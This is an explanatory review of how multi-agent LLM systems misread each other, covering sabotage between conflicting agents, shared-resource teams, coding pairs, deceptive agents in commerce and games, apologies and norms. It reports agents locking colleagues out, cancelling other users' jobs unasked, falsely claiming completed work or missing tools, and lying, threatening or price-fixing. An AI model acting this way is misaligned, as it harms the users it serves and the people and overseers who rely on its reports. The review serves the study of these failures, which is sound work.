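The outcome depended heavily on the model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never ended. Opus 4.8 and the two most capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. In some episodes, though, a Mythos agent locked the others out before letting them back in and negotiating a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly.

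### How much of the damage came from misreading?

The agents' orders really did conflict. The program could end up in only one language, so two of the three agents had to fail whatever they believed about each other. But they misread each other's motives, each assuming that a colleague with different instructions was a saboteur. An agent could have come close to the truth by asking what a copy of itself would be doing on that machine.

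How the truces came about suggests that this misreading caused much of the damage. In successful episodes, the agents recognized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then stopped escalating, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in, even though their instructions still conflicted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents stopped wrecking each other's work and instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

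Other evidence suggests that the conflict alone could lead to force. One Mythos Preview agent described the other two as "real colleagues" but still considered locking them out, because it worried that an endless fight would make the program unusable.

A simple example shows why such an agent might strike first. Suppose a working program is worth 10 to a user if it's in the language they requested and 4 if it's in another, while a broken program is worth nothing. If the agents fight to the end, every user gets 0. If they draw lots, each user can expect (10 + 4 + 4) / 3, or 6, so agents that understand this have good reason to stop an endless fight. But if an agent has a 90% chance of locking the others out, and a working program results either way, it can expect 9.4 for its user. It therefore has a reason to strike first even if it knows the others mean no harm.

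The experiment can't show how much of the sabotage each cause explains. Anthropic describes no comparison in which the agents knew from the start about each other and their different orders, and the agents that recognized the conflict may have been more restrained anyway. In the Harvard experiments with people, showing players what their partners had meant to do recovered a little more than half of the loss from noise, but the share may differ for AI agents in conflict over a server.

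### One agent for each user

Most agents that share a resource will have less extreme conflicts, in which a reasonable compromise exists. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies 77 such scenarios in four settings. It compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. Scenarios from three of the settings make up the paper's benchmark, MAMUBench.

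The table shows the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

| Setting | Team (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | What helped the team most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Code changes before a release | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% | A stated order of priority, with the last change dropped |
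| Urgent clinic appointments | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% | Firm instructions to book patients the same day and act on second-hand information |
| Group orders and bookings | About half the coordinator's rate | – | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

In the computing setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs. Each agent knows only how urgent its own user's jobs are, so someone has to compare jobs across users. In large teams, most agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The main problem seems to have been that nobody took charge, since adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator.

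Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen teams did this about four to seven times per episode, Sonnet 5 teams about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 teams never. A user whose job disappears overnight could easily take this for an attack. Yet episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents were removing less valuable work. The scores don't show whether the agents interfered to help the group or their own user.

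In the release setting, four users each want a code change included before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all. The teams processed pairs of changes in the right order only 19% to 49% of the time, while a random order would be right about half the time. The coordinator got 97% to 100% right. Once the agents knew the release manager's priorities, most of the gap disappeared. With a lead agent that also dropped the last change, both Claude models reached 97% of the best possible result.

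### Lost information in the clinic

The clinic setting lets researchers separate lost information from other causes. Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic through their own agents. To fit one in, a clinic agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. In half of the scenarios, each urgent patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the rest, the facts arrive over two to five calls and may reach different clinic agents.

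| Model | Team, scattered facts | Coordinator, scattered facts | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 70% | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| Sonnet 5 | 45% | 60% | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 45% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 68% | 76% | 83% | 92% |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, the team did nearly as well as the coordinator when all the facts came in one call, so lost information explains most of the gap between team and coordinator. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, the gap was about as large whether the facts came in one call or were scattered. In 57% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed a patient whose facts were scattered, the last agent to handle the patient already had every fact. Opus 5 agents tended to book the patient on a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment.

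Messages didn't help Opus 5 teams either. They succeeded 70% of the time with messages and 81% without them, though the agents could still read shared patient notes. But when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use what other callers had said and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't have these instructions.

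### Requests that nobody had read yet

In the last setting, personal assistants fill a shared food order or arrange a group trip. One user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the test is whether the final order respects it. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of the episodes that ended in an order. It could see the request when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of those episodes, because new messages reached an agent only between its turns.

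Agents honored 56% to 68% of the requests they had seen and 19% to 36% of those they hadn't. The midpoints of these ranges give an overall rate of about 47%. If every agent had seen the request in time, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been about 62%. Unread messages therefore explain part of the failure, but agents also overrode many requests they had seen.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with the two Claude models. In plain reruns, Opus 5 honored the request 46% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 30% of the time. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, these rates rose to 73% and 62%. Although a lead agent had been very useful with the computing budget, letting only the lead check out made almost no difference here, because it could still order too early.

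An AI judge also found that agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' episodes. Such claims can give other agents a false idea of what a user wants, but Paliskara and colleagues did not show that the claims caused the failures. They also did not compare the judge's verdicts with human ones.

Nobody measured what the agents in these four settings thought of each other's motives, so the results are not evidence that any agent mistook an error for hostility. They do show how such a misreading could begin. Someone who asks for a side dish and gets a full meal may feel ignored, as the translator did when a spam filter caught her partner's file. If the same agents had to share another order the next day, the one whose message went unread could hold it against the other.

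### Wrong beliefs about a partner's work

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, looked more directly at what agents believe about their partners. They gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent adds a different feature to the same program. The agents work in separate copies, which a tool merges at the end. They can message each other, but neither can see the other's copy. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features.

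The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Messages reduced clashes between the agents' edits but did not significantly increase success. The agents often agreed on which lines each would change without agreeing on what the code should do. Pairs that shared a plan in their first message clashed 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs. Asking more questions did not help, probably because agents already in trouble asked more of them.

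Khatua and colleagues then read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one case, an agent announced that it would add a set of filters at a certain point in the code. The other agent heard this but still wrote its own part as though the filters would not be there. This is a misreading of a partner's intentions, even though neither agent suspected the other of anything. With only 50 cases, the 42% could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

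Another 32% of the failures involved broken commitments. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program lacked the check. Its partner had believed the report and built on it, and could not have told whether the report was a mistake or a lie because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

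Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the wrong beliefs. Developers train models to require evidence before accepting a claim, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them, but two agents working in separate copies have to rely on claims they can't check. The experiment did not test this hypothesis, and later evidence suggests that agents rarely check their partners' claims.

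### How often is misalignment really misreading?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an older and much-cited study, seems to show that misunderstandings between agents are common. It introduced MAST, a taxonomy that sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: poor specifications, "inter-agent misalignment" and weak checking of results. Inter-agent misalignment accounted for about 32% of the failures. The study's public dataset contains 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, so the 32% figure is mainly of historical interest.

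The label also covers much more than false beliefs about a partner. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched 242 records with this label for clear cases in which one agent failed to consider what another knew, believed or intended. The record also had to show what the agent should have done instead. Only 39 records (16%) met these criteria. In one, a supervising agent kept sending passwords to an agent that needed an access token for a music service.

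The 16% figure excludes 258 records in which an agent's only partner was a program that executed code and so had no beliefs to misjudge. Among the records that were included, only clear cases counted as misreadings. Most of the others either failed for different reasons, such as faulty tools or protocols, or contained too little evidence, so some misreadings may be hidden among them. Of the 39 clear cases, 28 came from a single system running on GPT-4o.

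Ishfaq and Melo tried to train a small model on the clear cases so that it would reason better about its partners. The training changed the model too little to alter its answers, so the attempt doesn't show whether this kind of training works.

### Agents that agree too easily

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,211 multi-round debates in which groups of agents ended with a wrong answer. The main problems, rather than suspicion, were failures to correct an earlier mistake (94.9% of these debates) and problems with how the group reached agreement (83.4%). The first figure is less striking than it looks, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something.

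About 91% of successful debates also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, but agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones. Many failures appeared in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Correct minority views often got lost, more so in larger groups of agents.

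Giving agents better information helped more than reorganizing the team. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference overall. The models were open, and some were quite small, so stronger models may fail less often or in other ways.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found a similar lack of skepticism in stronger models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations and held private documents, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one run, an agent said it couldn't access the web because its browser tool was off, although it could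 have fetched pages another way. Other agents tend to accept such claims and stop trying.

Some of these mistakes look like deception. A lead agent working on an antitrust case reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided". Another agent had the report, but the lead had never contacted that agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell this from a deliberate lie without the logs. They could check the logs, but a client or opposing lawyer usually can't, and might well assume bad faith.

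Agents can also give a partner too little credit. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, but each agent knew something the others did not. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Some agents never mentioned what only they knew, and others mentioned it but gave way to the apparent consensus.

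### When suspicion is justified

Agents with opposing interests sometimes deceive each other. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which language-model agents run competing vending-machine businesses for a year and each tries to make as much profit as possible. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs.

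The misaligned emails, one in eight of the total, were not necessarily hostile to their recipients. False claims were the most common type, and an email counted as misaligned if the simulator's records contradicted it, even if the sender had made an honest mistake. A price-fixing proposal harms customers, but it is an offer of cooperation to the competitor who receives it. Still, an agent that always assumed good faith in this market would sometimes be wrong, and a rival could profit from that.

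An agent that had received a misaligned email was more likely to send one back, with odds 1.65 times as high. At those odds, a 12% chance would become about 18%. The pattern resembles the echo effect between two tit-for-tat players, and an honest mistake about stock levels could in principle set it off. But Li and colleagues only observed the emails, so they don't claim that one caused the other. Agents were also more likely to send misaligned emails when their own stock was low, with odds 1.58 times as high.

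A partner's explanation doesn't prove that a defection was accidental, because deceptive agents can send the same messages as honest ones. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports that honest agents used messages to restore their reputations after accidental defections, while deceptive agents used them as an alibi.

Agents can do better by comparing claims from several sources. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, without being warned that any of them might be unreliable. One scout sometimes lied, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict what the honest scouts said. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that became more suspicious of everyone might reject some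 of these lies, but it would probably do worse in the group decisions, where the correct answer depended on believing a lone dissenter.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer Claude models are better at ending feuds and spotting liars, but some of their apparent progress in working together came from agents avoiding each other. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours and counted how many proposed code changes made it into the shared program. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but each agent largely kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both completed most of its changes and regularly worked on files that other agents had written.

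Sonnet 5 nevertheless did poorly when its agents had to share a computing budget, so skill in one kind of teamwork does not guarantee skill in another. Opus 5 teams did better than Sonnet 5 teams at sharing the budget. In the clinic, they did better when the facts were scattered but worse when all the facts came in one call. In *Worse Together*, no model's team matched its coordinator in every setting without extra help.

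Anthropic's comparisons are also limited because every agent in the feud over the program faced copies of itself, and all the models came from one developer. Vending-Bench Arena mixed models from several developers, 13 in all. There, models that ran a more profitable business on their own were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that stronger models took particular advantage of weaker ones.

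## Can messages and apologies repair a misunderstanding?

A message can repair a misunderstanding if the recipient has good reason to believe it. When the first translator's network comes back, he can write that the file was ready on Monday. But a translator who had spent Monday on better-paid work could blame the network too, so the value of the explanation depends on how often people in his position lie.

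### When is a costless message believable?

Cheap talk means messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind no one. In the stag hunt used earlier, "I'll hunt stag" is believable even though it is cheap talk. A hunter who plans to hunt stag needs the partner to join, which is a reason to announce the plan. A hunter who plans to take the hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by lying.

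A small change in the payoffs removes this assurance. In Mahadew and Shock's stag hunt, a lone hare hunter got 3, but two hare hunters got only 2 each. A hare hunter gains 1 by persuading the partner to hunt stag, so stag hunters and hare hunters both have a reason to promise to hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, a successful lie gains a defector even more, raising the payoff from 1 to 5.

Messages can fail even when the agents' interests agree. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, note that the theory allows for "babbling" equilibria, in which messages carry no information. If recipients ignore every message, senders have no reason to choose their words carefully, so recipients are right to ignore the messages.

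The same reasoning applies to excuses after a defection. With 5% noise and 90% trust, the chance that a defection was an accident is about 32%. Suppose everyone who slipped says so, and a share q of deliberate defectors makes the same claim. After hearing the excuse, the recipient should put the chance of an accident at

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095q).

If all deliberate defectors lie, the chance that the defection was an accident stays at 32% after the excuse. If half of them lie, it rises to 49%, and if one in ten does, to 83%.

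### How honest are people about their intentions?

Arechar and colleagues tested such messages on 312 people in Nottingham. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed one move in eight, as in the main Harvard sessions. In some sessions, players had to send a message with each move saying which move they had chosen. They sent it before learning whether the computer had reversed the move. The partner then saw the message and the resulting move together.

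| Benefit of cooperation to the partner | First-round cooperation, no messages | First-round cooperation, messages | All rounds, no messages | All rounds, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times its cost | 39% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| 2 times its cost | 47% | 60% | 33% | 44% |

Messages helped only at the higher benefit. The evidence that they hurt at the lower one is weaker, since the drop from 39% to 28% was marginally significant and the drop from 25% to 21% could easily be chance. Arechar and colleagues suggest that at the higher benefit, many players were willing to cooperate but unsure of their partners, and honest messages made the risk more worthwhile. At the lower benefit, simple strategies could not sustain cooperation, so claiming to have meant well was less credible and may have made players more suspicious.

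Accurate information about intentions helps at the lower benefit. Cooperation there nearly doubled when Rand and colleagues showed players what their partners had really chosen, and those players usually responded to the intention rather than the result. In the Nottingham experiment, when a partner's message differed from the move, players followed the message only 34% of the time.

Players had good reason to be wary of each other's messages. Although 78% of messages were true at the higher benefit and 68% at the lower one, more than nine in ten players lied at least once. Almost every lie was a defector's claim to have cooperated, and people who defected on purpose made this claim about 40% of the time. When a player saw a defection together with a claim of good intentions, the defection was an accident 24% of the time at the higher benefit and about 8% at the lower one. Without the message,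 the figures would have been about 10% and 4%. The claims were therefore informative, but most of those that came with a defection were false.

Players were more likely to forgive a partner with a good record. At the higher benefit, if the partner had cooperated and said so in the previous round, 52% forgave a defection that came with a claim of good intentions, compared with 29% for one that the partner admitted. When a partner defected twice in a row and claimed good intentions both times, forgiveness fell to 16%.

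At the lower benefit, players who always defected and always claimed to have cooperated earned more than any other group. At the higher benefit, they earned about as much as honest cooperators, yet only about 6% of players behaved this way. Messages worked there partly because people were reluctant to lie, and an AI agent may not share that reluctance.

### One conversation or many?

Richer conversation can also correct errors that the sender doesn't know about. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) studied 458 people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 10% noise. Some pairs could not communicate, some could chat freely only before the first round, and others could chat before every round. Unlike the messages in the e-mail game, chat messages always arrived.

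When players could see each other's true moves, talking increased cooperation mostly through the opening chat. When they saw only noisy signals, cooperation began high after the opening chat but then declined. It remained stable only if pairs could talk before every round. Talking also made players more willing to overlook a defection and to return to cooperation after retaliating.

In one version, each player saw only their own signal of the partner's move, as in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues. Many players truthfully reported what they had seen. Such a report would help the translators after the spam filter catches the file, because if one writes "nothing arrived", the other can send it again.

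### What does a costly apology add?

An apology is less attractive to exploiters if they must also compensate their partner. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) simulated players who could agree in advance to cooperate in every round. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. If a player defected, the agreement ended and that player had to give the partner 4. The most successful players then usually defected for the rest of the game, so a single mistake could end a good partnership.

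The researchers then let players preserve the agreement by apologising and paying the partner an amount γ. Suppose the partner always cooperates and there is no noise. A player who also cooperates earns 2 − 1 = 1 a round, while an exploiter who defects and apologises every time earns 2 − γ. If an apology costs 0.5, the exploiter earns 1.5, more than the cooperator. If it costs 2, the exploiter earns nothing. Exploiting earns less than cooperating whenever an apology costs more than cooperation does.

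Honest players pay as much per apology as dishonest ones but need to apologize less often. With 10% noise and a payment of 2 per apology, an honest player pays its partner about 0.2 per round, and an equally honest partner pays back the same amount on average.

In the simulations, apologies worked best when making one reduced a player's payoff by more than cooperating did, but by less than the penalty for breaking the agreement. Players who cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave in return then came to dominate the population. If the reduction was too small, players who repeatedly defected and apologised took over, and cooperation fell below its level without apologies. If it was far too large, the vengeful players did best again. Players who demanded a larger apology than they offered always did badly.

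Real partners may not be able to meet the model's conditions. Someone has to make sure that the payment arrives, and both sides have to agree on who defected and know roughly what cooperation costs. If cooperation costs the partner 3 instead of 1, the partner can gain by defecting and then paying an apology price of 2.

### Messages between language-model agents

Messages can increase cooperation among AI agents without clearing up any misunderstanding. Lorè and colleagues had 19,200 pairs of agents, built on four small models, play four games for ten rounds each. With messages, agents changed their move between rounds 18.9% of the time, down from 63.8% without them, and mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. But without messages, two of the models switched moves almost every round, even in a game where cooperating is always better for the individual.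 Messages seem mainly to have made these agents less erratic.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) gives better evidence about repair because its game included noise. Copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the software flipped 10% of their moves. Neutral agents pursued their own payoff. Benevolent agents were told to care about the partner's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first, and could consider misleading the partner.

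When neutral agents could send messages, they returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22% of the time, compared with 9% when they could not. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated in different rounds, and from round 20 they defected continuously. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating after that. Even with messages, though, most rounds of mutual defection led to more defection.

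The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1% and benevolent agents none. In this game, a partner could respond to lies by no longer cooperating with the liar. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the agents' earnings to simulate evolution, deceivers died out when agents could send messages. Without messages, a population of deceivers was stable in 26% of the simulations.

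### Why lies pay better in a group

The same researchers also tested groups of four. In each round, an agent could either harvest apples, which the harvesters divided among themselves, or clean up waste, which earned it nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so the group needed an average of two cleaners a round. Too much waste reduced the harvest for everyone.

The table shows average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

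| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

Messages nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff and made everyone else worse off. The deceiver claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when messages were available, so the deceiver had more apples to take.

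In a two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating with a liar harms only the liar, but in the group, an agent that stops cleaning leaves 4 more units of waste a round, which also harms the two honest agents. The agents could see who had harvested in earlier rounds but could not keep anyone away from the apples. Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that the messages went to the whole group, so no particular agent was responsible for confronting the liar.

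These results come from one small model, and only a few lines of instructions defined its agents' characters, so the exact payoffs may differ in other systems. The difference between pairs and groups is more general because it results from whom a punishment can affect.

### Do AI agents act on their apologies?

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied apologies by four commercial models in 8,640 game records. The researchers made up the outcome of a round that the agents had not played, then told two copies of the same model what each had done in it. Each copy decided whether to apologise. Both then saw the other's decision and any message, and chose one more move before the experiment ended.

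GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised almost every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Claude Opus 4.8's decision to apologise depended more on earlier apologies. After mutual defection, it apologised about 98% of the time if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but only 42% of the time if only it had apologised.

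In some of the records, an apologising agent could also take over part of its partner's penalty. The table covers cases where the apologising agent had defected against a cooperating partner. The first two columns of figures come from the experiment without compensation.

| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Apologies with compensation, out of 30 | Mutual cooperation after compensation |
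|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 | 3% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the agent would cooperate next. Mistral's apologies predicted cooperation poorly. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% of the time if it hadn't.

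Gemini's partners often defected after an apology, but the apology may still have worked. Recovery under contrite tit-for-tat also begins with one round of retaliation, and the experiment ended too soon to show whether Gemini's pairs would have returned to cooperation.

Compensation may have helped Gemini. All eight of its apologies with a payment led to mutual cooperation, while its partner defected after 18 of the 22 without one. Its payments averaged 5, which split the partner's penalty of 10 evenly. For Claude, 21% of paid apologies led to mutual cooperation, compared with 56% of unpaid ones. The agents chose when to pay, so neither comparison shows what the payment caused. This was also a weak test of costly apologies, because the payments changed only the penalties that the agents saw before their last move, not later payoffs.

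Some apparently broken promises may have come from confusion about the option labels. The game labelled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", but Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing Option A. An agent that then chose Option A did what it had said, but a partner that relied on the word "cooperate" would have expected Option B.

### Which messages deserve a response?

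A message is useful if it helps the recipient predict the sender's next move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured this in bits, where one bit is enough to tell the recipient which of two equally likely moves the sender will make. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents carried about half a bit, while those from deceptive agents carried 0.02 bits. A recipient that doesn't know which kind of partner it has can compare the partner's past messages with what it did next.

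Independent evidence makes a message even more useful, because the recipient doesn't have to wait for a pattern of lies to appear. For example, the translator could forward the network company's outage notice. An AI sender's own reasoning may not be enough evidence. The deceptive agents' written reasoning didn't show whether they meant to keep a promise, but a program that read the model's internal activity could tell planned lies from promises broken by noise. That test included only 25 promises broken by noise, and an agent dealing with another company's model would rarely have access to its internal activity.

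Even a checkable message does little good if the recipient acts before reading it, as many of the food-ordering agents did, or has no suitable response to a lie. The agents in the apple game could have compared each promise to clean with the record of who harvested. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test a version in which the group could exclude a liar from the harvest, so it is unclear how much of the deceiver's gain such a rule would remove.

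## When do shared norms prevent misreading?

A norm is a shared rule about how to act or how to judge others' actions, upheld by expectation or sanction. It can prevent a misreading before anyone has to send a message, if the agents actually share it and can see when someone breaks it.

When two cars meet on a narrow road with no rule about which side to use, considerate and reckless drivers are each as likely to go left as right, so you can't tell which kind a driver is from the side they choose. Now suppose the rule is to keep right, 5% of drivers are reckless, and considerate drivers follow the rule 99% of the time while reckless drivers follow it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a driver on the right has a 4% chance of being reckless, and a driver on the left has a 51% chance. With a norm like this, people can usually ignore each other's motives and pay attention to the rare departures.

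A norm can also make misreadings worse. Suppose 10% of considerate drivers are visitors from a country where people keep left. The chance that a driver on the left is reckless is then only 9%, but someone who doesn't know about the visitors will still put it at 51%.

### Making a turn visible

On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner Andrea Doria and the Swedish liner Stockholm approached each other off Nantucket. The Andrea Doria was in fog, and for most of the approach each crew could see the other ship only on radar. The Andrea Doria's officers believed the Stockholm was slightly to their right and would pass on that side, so they turned about 4 degrees left to leave more room. The officer in charge of the Stockholm believed the Andrea Doria would pass on his left. When he saw its lights, he turned right, also to leave more room. The Andrea Doria's crew saw the Stockholm turning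 toward them and swung hard left, across its bow. The collision killed 51 people. The owners settled before any court decided who was to blame.

The Andrea Doria's first turn was too small for the other crew to learn much from it. After one nautical mile, a 4-degree turn takes a ship only about 130 metres from its old track, while a 30-degree turn takes it about 930 metres away. The current collision rules date from 1972. Rule 8(b), as printed in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), the official American text, requires a change of course or speed to be large enough, if circumstances allow, "to be readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar". Under the same rule, crews should also avoid a series of small changes.

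Other rules reduce the need to guess. Crews in any doubt about the risk of collision must assume it exists, and they must not rely on scanty radar information. In a narrow channel, a crew that can overtake only if the ship ahead makes room must signal its intention. The crew ahead signals back if it agrees, and can sound a different signal if it is unsure.

A norm can't coordinate agents that disagree about which situation they are in. The rules of 1956 already required ships meeting head-on to turn right, but neither liner's crew thought they were meeting head-on, so clearer turns might not have saved the two ships.

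### Who gives way?

In February 2016, a self-driving Google test car in Mountain View, California, moved to the right side of a wide lane to make a turn and found sandbags in its way. It let some traffic pass, then pulled back toward the middle of the lane at about 2 miles an hour and hit the side of a city bus. Both the software and the human test driver had predicted that the bus would let the car in. The bus driver apparently expected the car to wait. The crash injured no one. Google accepted some of the responsibility and adjusted its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to give way less often.

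Even identical cars need a rule for which goes first, because if each waits for the other, neither will move. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 video of two driverless Waymo cars failing to coordinate as a real example of this problem.

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide who goes first. In 3,456 trials, one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle on crossing paths, and each could only speed up or slow down. Players earned points for going first and lost points for changing speed, and both received a large penalty if they collided. In the best trials, one player accelerated through while the other held a steady speed, so both could tell early how the encounter would end. In less successful trials, both sped up and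 then both slowed down. The player whose starting position and speed gave them an advantage usually went first. When neither had an advantage, the vehicle went first more often.

Yang and colleagues turned these patterns into three principles: make the outcome predictable early, have one side claim priority while the other yields, and respect whoever has the advantage. They then gave five language models recorded moments from the trials and asked what to do next. Telling the models to infer the other player's intent did not significantly improve on a plain description of the task. Telling them to put safety first made collisions less likely but made the models too cautious. When given the three principles, three of the five models had a lower estimated collision risk than people and still went first about as often.

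The principles also helped in live games with people. A lightweight program based on them had a total score nearly four times the baseline program's and 43% higher than that of human pairs. This is good evidence that a norm can work better than an instruction to guess intentions, at least when agents have only seconds to act. But the principles came from the same simple game that Yang and colleagues used to test them, and drivers elsewhere may have other habits.

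### Private codes

Ships' officers and drivers learn written rules, but programs trained in self-play often develop their own conventions, which outsiders can easily misread. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players try to build five stacks, one per color, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A hint points out all of a partner's cards of one color or number. Hints are limited and three wrong plays end the game, so experienced players use hints to convey more than their literal content.

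Private codes can fail badly with partners that did not learn them. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), programs trained in self-play on a cooperative card game averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 with programs trained separately by the same method. In one mismatched pair, one program used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

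Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, is easiest to understand through a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Programs trained through self-play each settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't know which, so two of them match only one time in nine. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that both strangers can single out.

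Let J(π, π′) be the average score when one player follows policy π and the other follows π′. Self-play maximizes J(π, π), while Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π, φ(π)) over every relabeling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a policy can no longer gain by always choosing the same one.

Hu and colleagues trained programs to play Hanabi with the colors shuffled, a method called Other-Play. This raised the average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. When the programs also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, they scored 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play program and 9.15 with a self-play program. Some private codes survived the shuffling because a program can give every color hint the same secret meaning,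 as one program did by using them all to mean "play your fifth card".

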